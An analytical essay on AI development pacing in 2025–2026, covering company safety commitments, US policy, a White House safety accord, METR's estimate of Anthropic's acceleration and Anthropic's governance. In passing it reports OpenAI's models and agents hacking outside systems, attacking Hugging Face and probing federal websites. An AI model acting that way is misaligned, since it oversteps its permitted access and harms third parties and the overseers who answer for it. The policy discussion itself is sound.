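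### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The other large American developers have promised less than Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, none has adopted a similar waiting period or stopped training its most capable models in order to pace development.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House agreement in September. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and the head of its AI safety and alignment work, Anca Dragan, signed the July statement. A Google researcher who also signed it listed DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the leaders who publicly support having the ability to slow down, though that isn't a commitment to use it.

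**Meta.** Mark Zuckerberg also signed at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he described the layers of auditing and control that companies had agreed to, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Auditing can reveal problems that justify a delay, but Zuckerberg's reported remarks did not endorse pacing. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, went further than the company in a comment on the July statement, warning of "unprecedented social and safety risks".

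**xAI.** Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay and signed the White House agreement. In March 2023 he also signed the open letter asking for a six-month pause, but he launched xAI the same year to compete with OpenAI. His agreement with Amodei would mean more if xAI invited evaluators or delayed a model.

**Microsoft** did not sign the White House agreement and has made no known public commitment on pacing since September. In December 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its work on advanced AI, said the company would not continue developing a system that might escape its control. That is a promise to stop in an extreme case, but not to slow down in advance. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it could benefit from OpenAI's progress while training its own models.

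Some companies have stayed silent, which is a problem for Amodei's voluntary approach. If only Anthropic and OpenAI slow down, the others can hire their staff, win their customers and catch up. That gives Anthropic and OpenAI a commercial reason to want binding rules for every company.

### Company rules on surveillance and persuasion

The companies' ordinary usage rules already forbid much of the surveillance Amodei fears. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 ban profiling people to infer sensitive attributes, scoring them on their social behaviour and building facial recognition databases without consent. Anthropic's rules from September 2025 ban tracking people's location or communications without consent, and identifying material for a government to censor. Google bars customers of its generative AI services from tracking or monitoring people without consent. xAI's rules are more general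 and mostly require users to obey the law and avoid harming people.

These rules would keep a police state from using the companies' models if every customer followed them, but they have two large gaps. The first is that governments can negotiate different terms, as the US military did, and OpenAI's policies allow national security and intelligence work that the company has reviewed and approved. The second is downloadable models. Meta's licence for its open Llama models restricts the collection of sensitive personal information, but Meta can't see what people do with a copy on their own computers.

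Google also weakened its general position in February 2025, when it removed from its AI principles a promise not to pursue surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, along with a similar promise about weapons. The ban for ordinary customers remained, but Google gave up a public commitment that people could have cited against its government contracts.

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company enforcing a limit against a state. In September 2025, it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli military, saying it doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. But it acted only after journalists reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and the unit could move its data to another provider.

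On persuasion, the companies disagree about whether it belongs in their safety frameworks, the documents that explain which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them:

- **OpenAI** included persuasion among four tracked risks in 2023, then dropped it in April 2025. It said it would deal with the problem through usage rules and investigations of influence campaigns instead. Its rules ban manipulation and the use of its services for political campaigning.
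- **Google DeepMind** moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.
- **Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft** set no persuasion threshold in the frameworks they had in 2025. Anthropic's omission is the most surprising, since Amodei thinks powerful AI might brainwash most people.

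Usage rules may be enough for today's models, but they can't reveal that a new model is far more persuasive. Google DeepMind's approach could, so it is the better of the two if Amodei's forecast has any chance of being right. Testers would also have to examine versions trained specifically to persuade, because a government or campaign could create one.

Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests also covers manipulation, but such tests look for a model that manipulates people on its own initiative. A model could pass them and still write excellent propaganda for a government that told it what to say.

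The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI signed the code's safety chapter, although OpenAI had just removed that risk from its own framework. Meta refused to sign.

### What the US government has done

Trump's policy has been less consistent than his speeches. In January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of very large models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that revived part of the idea. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier.

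The new order created a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. PPC Land reports that the final version allows 30 days for this review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and that the delay followed objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The order also set up a clearinghouse for information about AI and cybersecurity.

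Even the 90-day version would have differed greatly from Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The review covers a model's public release, so the developer can keep using the model internally to build the next one. Amodei's rule would restrict that internal use. The order can help the government prepare for a dangerous model, but it does almost nothing to slow research.

Meanwhile, the government was using much stronger powers. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The government had already blocked releases, one of the powers Amodei had asked Congress to create in June. But it did so with few rules and little transparency, which gives companies less protection against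 arbitrary decisions than the process he proposed.

By September, Trump publicly opposed slowing AI development. Condon reports that Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Trump said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China "by a lot", and that he intended to keep that lead.

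Amodei thinks the US lead in AI allows the country to slow down safely, while Trump sees the lead as an achievement that slowing down would throw away. Trump's view makes sense if AI's dangers are exaggerated, as he believes, but if they are real, a large lead is of little use unless the country gives up some of it to make its own systems safe.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed a short agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The term "super intelligence" comes from an order Trump signed the same day, which tells federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", so it doesn't imply that the agreement covers only systems more capable than people.

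The accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
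3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from auditors would make warnings harder to ignore, but its power to act on them would vary between companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

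The accord does not cover the pace of development. A company could improve its models as fast as possible and still pass every audit, provided its controls worked as described. The accord also does not cover governments' use of AI for surveillance or propaganda, which is unsurprising because it is an agreement between a government and its suppliers.

It also creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Until then, a company that broke its promise would mainly risk embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes punish companies for deceiving consumers with false promises, but Trump is unlikely to encourage this because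 he favours self-policing.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They could use these meetings to negotiate common waiting periods or capability thresholds. Trump's support might make the meetings less legally risky, but it can't exempt the companies from competition law, and he has given no sign that he wants them to discuss slowing down.

### Who could enforce what

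The proposals and existing measures differ most in who can make a company comply:

| Measure | Who would enforce it | What they would measure | What binds companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July employee statement | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Amodei's November principles | Federal agencies | Capabilities, alignment, security and safeguards | A law, if Congress passed one |
| OpenAI's November essay | Not specified | Perplexity, and whether people can monitor models | An agreement between companies, if they made one |
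| OpenAI's embedded assessments | OpenAI, with public reports by evaluators | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring, within an agreed scope | Contracts with four organisations |
| June executive order | Nobody | Frontier models before release | Nothing, as the review is voluntary |
| Export controls on models | The US government | Dangerous capabilities, under few published rules | Existing law |
| White House Accord | Company boards and the auditors they hire | Whether internal controls work | A public promise |
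| EU rules for general-purpose AI | The European Commission | Serious risks, including harmful manipulation | The AI Act |

Of the American measures in the table, only export controls have stopped a company from offering a model it wanted to sell. They are a poor substitute for a law on the pace of AI development, because they restrict who may use a model but not how quickly its developer trains another. European regulators can fine companies for breaking the AI Act, but a developer could avoid the fines by releasing a model later in Europe than elsewhere, and continue its research in the United States.

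### What might change in the new Congress

Democrats are set to control the House when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions on AI development are building. A House majority can summon executives, demand documents and add its proposals to spending or defence bills that Congress has to pass. The Senate has already opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

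Passing a law will be much harder. Trump could veto a bill on pacing, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. The White House has also proposed nearly the opposite policy, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress had not enacted the proposal as of July.

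The administration and the companies may have some room to bargain, because the administration wants one national standard and the companies want predictable rules. Congress could override some state laws and, in return, require incident reports and outside audits, much of which the six companies have already promised. Mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents would be especially easy to defend after OpenAI's agents probed federal websites over the summer. Mandatory waiting periods and a power to stop training are much less likely while Trump is president, unless he changes his mind after another serious incident.

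## Does Anthropic's conduct match his argument?

Amodei plans to lobby for new laws himself. In early December he answered a critic on X with a long defence of Anthropic's political record, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) printed in Chinese. He expected the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and promised to be deeply involved, in the states and in Washington. Some of the safety advocates he hopes to work with no longer trust his company.

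Several of the critics' complaints are justified, but they don't settle whether AI development should slow down, because Anthropic could break its promises and still be right about the danger. Its honesty matters to the argument mainly where the evidence comes from inside the company and outsiders can't check it.

### Would the rules favour large companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In one form of regulatory capture, companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

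Amodei says he looked into the charge of regulatory capture in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. He spent hours a day for several weeks working on amendments, and read economic theory about capture. He decided that capture happens in some industries, but that the way critics apply it to AI makes basically no sense.

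The bill's fate is better evidence than his reading of it. By his account, every large AI company detested the bill, and the industry still found it too strict after Anthropic's amendments. The governor vetoed it. Large companies would be unlikely to fight rules that protected them from competition.

Anthropic's June framework would also exempt small companies. The burden would be heaviest for companies just above the framework's revenue limit of $500 million. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company at that limit would spend 10% of its revenue, while Anthropic would spend about 0.15% at its early 2026 rate of revenue. Congress could narrow that gap by charging for inspections in proportion to revenue.

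Karpf makes a subtler version of the charge. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so competitors would have to change more. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. His worry is fair for embedded evaluators but less convincing for capability thresholds, because the company with the most capable model reaches each threshold first. A general slowdown could still help Anthropic by giving challengers fewer chances to overtake it.

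Karpf also objected that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. That was a reasonable reading of the September essay, but it doesn't fit the November principles, which would let an agency stop a company's AI training. If those principles turned out to favour Anthropic, Congress should change them, but the risks they address would be the same.

### Is Anthropic speeding up the race?

Karpf predicted that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would lose their independence. He had seen the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and thought an evaluator earning a fifth as much would eventually apply for one. His prediction had an early test on 5 November 2026, when METR published the results of its work inside the company and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating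 AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei had called for a slowdown while the assessment was under way.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

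The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025, and included models that Anthropic had never released:

| Estimate | Later rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
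| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less specialised in passing benchmarks than other companies' models. The finding also covers only tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can grade, and progress on messier work could be slower.

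METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, other causes alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff believed AI was helping them much more than this. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But research may not speed up by as much, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still take weeks to produce a result, and it may fail.

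Most of the progress METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, so the finding doesn't show that he ignored his own advice. It does show how much he is asking for, since Anthropic would have to halve its rate of improvement just to return to its earlier pace. Its 14-day wait and delayed training run will fall far short of that. METR also didn't estimate how fast rivals would be moving if Anthropic had never existed, and critics would need that estimate to blame Anthropic for the speed of the whole race.

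The first step in Amodei's case for slowing down is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and METR's assessment now provides outside support for that claim.

### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic's own account of the acceleration was less candid. In a public risk report in August, it described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version that METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

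The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader could easily take it to mean a factor of 1.3. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

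This was the second such problem. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied in November that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made those conclusions harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other companies go faster. That reason is consistent with wanting to slow the industry down, but it is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep its methods secret.

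METR published an unwelcome conclusion, which counts against Karpf's prediction, though eleven weeks is too short to test his point about careers. His point about power is better supported, because Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House had introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, while leaving child safety laws in place. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending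 a model because of catastrophic risk.

The draft was weak in other ways. Outside evaluators could have certified themselves, without a licence or any official standards. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

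Hashim says the draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment, and on automated AI research. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have made the rules stricter. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's belief that AI now changes faster than legislatures can act.

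It also contradicted Anthropic's public statements. In June, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. Anthropic's draft would have overridden Illinois's law, which Amodei considers the strongest in the country and says Anthropic played a key part in passing.

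*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company soon promised to revise the wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough". Amodei later admitted that the draft overrode too much state law and should not have looked like a complete bill. He took responsibility, but said he hadn't read it. Some congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's June framework in legal language, and he regarded the draft as one early contribution to a long process. He wrote that he would have read every word twice if it had been a major effort to pass a law.

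This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because congressional staff could have copied the text into a real bill whether or not Amodei had read it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company would accept. Amodei also wrote in December that Anthropic advocates the same things in private as in public, but by his own account of the draft, that wasn't true of state laws.

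He has a better defence of involving the courts. An agency that can block any model without explaining itself may become careless and approve too many, and having to justify its decisions to a judge may make it investigate more thoroughly. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon gives it good reason to fear arbitrary decisions. But Congress could require the agency to give reasons and allow appeals without telling judges to ignore the experts and weigh only the downsides of blocking a model.

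The October draft is a good reason for Congress not to let Anthropic write the law. The five principles Amodei published six weeks later are much stronger, and lawmakers can judge them on their merits. Amodei says Anthropic will support bills that match the principles and seek changes to those that don't. Its record over the next few months will show whether the draft was a mistake or what the company wanted.

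### The promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds and required stronger safeguards at each one. The company promised to pause training of more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much more conditional promise to consider delaying a model if the company believed both that it had a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe was serious. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues similarly in the revised policy that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

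That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. The original promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what competitors did. Anthropic gave it up as its models were becoming more dangerous, which is when people would most want to rely on it.

When Anthropic weakened its promise about what it would do, it promised more openness in exchange, including regular risk reports. METR found problems in those reports in February and August, so Anthropic has carried out its promise of openness imperfectly.

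Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Nobody outside the company can check whether that condition is met, and the people deciding would have a lot to lose by stopping. He recently delayed a training run, which shows that Anthropic will still make some sacrifices. But the change in February shows that even a company founded to be careful found an unconditional promise too hard to keep, which supports his argument that the law must bind everyone.

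### Does the Race to the Top work?

Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. He calls this the "Race to the Top", and in his November essay he distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they may adopt its practices to avoid losing employees, customers or good publicity. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people help others by pursuing their own interests.

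The record is mixed:

| What Anthropic did | What rivals did | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November | OpenAI had its own plans |
| Published capability thresholds in September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months | Governments were asking for safety policies |
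| Restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | OpenAI prepared a limited release of a comparable model | OpenAI faced the same hacking risk |
| Kept its limits on military surveillance | xAI and Google accepted looser terms, and OpenAI later strengthened its own | Critics had attacked OpenAI's deal |
| Promised embedded evaluators in September 2026 | OpenAI made the same promise that day, but delivered less | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |
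| Began waiting 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | No rival is known to have followed | The practice is new |

Rivals have been fairly quick to copy documents and inspections, but as far as is known, none has copied a step that slows its own research when nothing has gone wrong. Amodei now needs them to take that kind of step, so the Race to the Top probably can't achieve pacing without a law.

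Competition can also lower standards. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without similar ones. Anthropic used a related argument when it weakened its promise to pause. Anthropic also doesn't always lead on standards, and Google DeepMind did so with its threshold for harmful manipulation.

Mowshowitz likes Amodei's habit of asking new employees to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, but notes that candidates who want to fit in may praise whichever practice they think Anthropic values, which could lead other companies to overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. His larger complaint, that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, is harder to test. ChatGPT started the commercial rush without Anthropic's help, but Anthropic has grown so fast that it must have intensified the rush.

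### The case for leaving

In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal entitled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He disagrees with the argument that people who worry about AI have a good reason to work at Anthropic if it makes the industry safer.

Some employees have left Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. According to the Center for AI Safety, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

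People who give up well-paid jobs are probably sincere, and they know things outsiders don't. But many equally well-informed people have stayed, including some who think the danger is extreme, so the resignations alone don't show whether Anthropic does more good than harm. The resignations are also a poor argument against pacing, because Coxon fears much the same outcome as Amodei but thinks Anthropic is doing too little to prevent it.

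Bengio's advice would have the most effect if many people took it at once, because a mass departure might slow a company down and would attract attention. If only the most worried researchers left, one by one, their employers could carry on with fewer people willing to object. Under Amodei's strategy, worried researchers who stay may help build the systems they fear.

### The stock market listing and who controls Anthropic

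Karpf says Amodei's concern for safety clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Chan and Huamani reported in early November that Anthropic planned to list its shares that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Altman, by contrast, has said he would delay OpenAI's listing for safety reasons.

Anthropic's listing should add little of the usual pressure for growth, because under its prospectus shareholders have little power to replace directors who disappoint them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

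So investors can't vote to make Anthropic speed up. They can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips and harder to keep employees who are partly paid in stock. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh its mission against profit, but the company still needs money to build its next model.

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. That reduces their financial interest in rapid growth, though the remaining 20% could still be worth a fortune. They can give the equity away without losing their special vote, so the pledge doesn't reduce their power, even though Amodei himself counts AI companies among the actors to fear.

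The trust is the main check on the founders within the company, because a board it chose could replace Amodei or order a slowdown. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. A law that let an outside agency stop a training run would give the public a check that didn't depend on the founders or the trustees.
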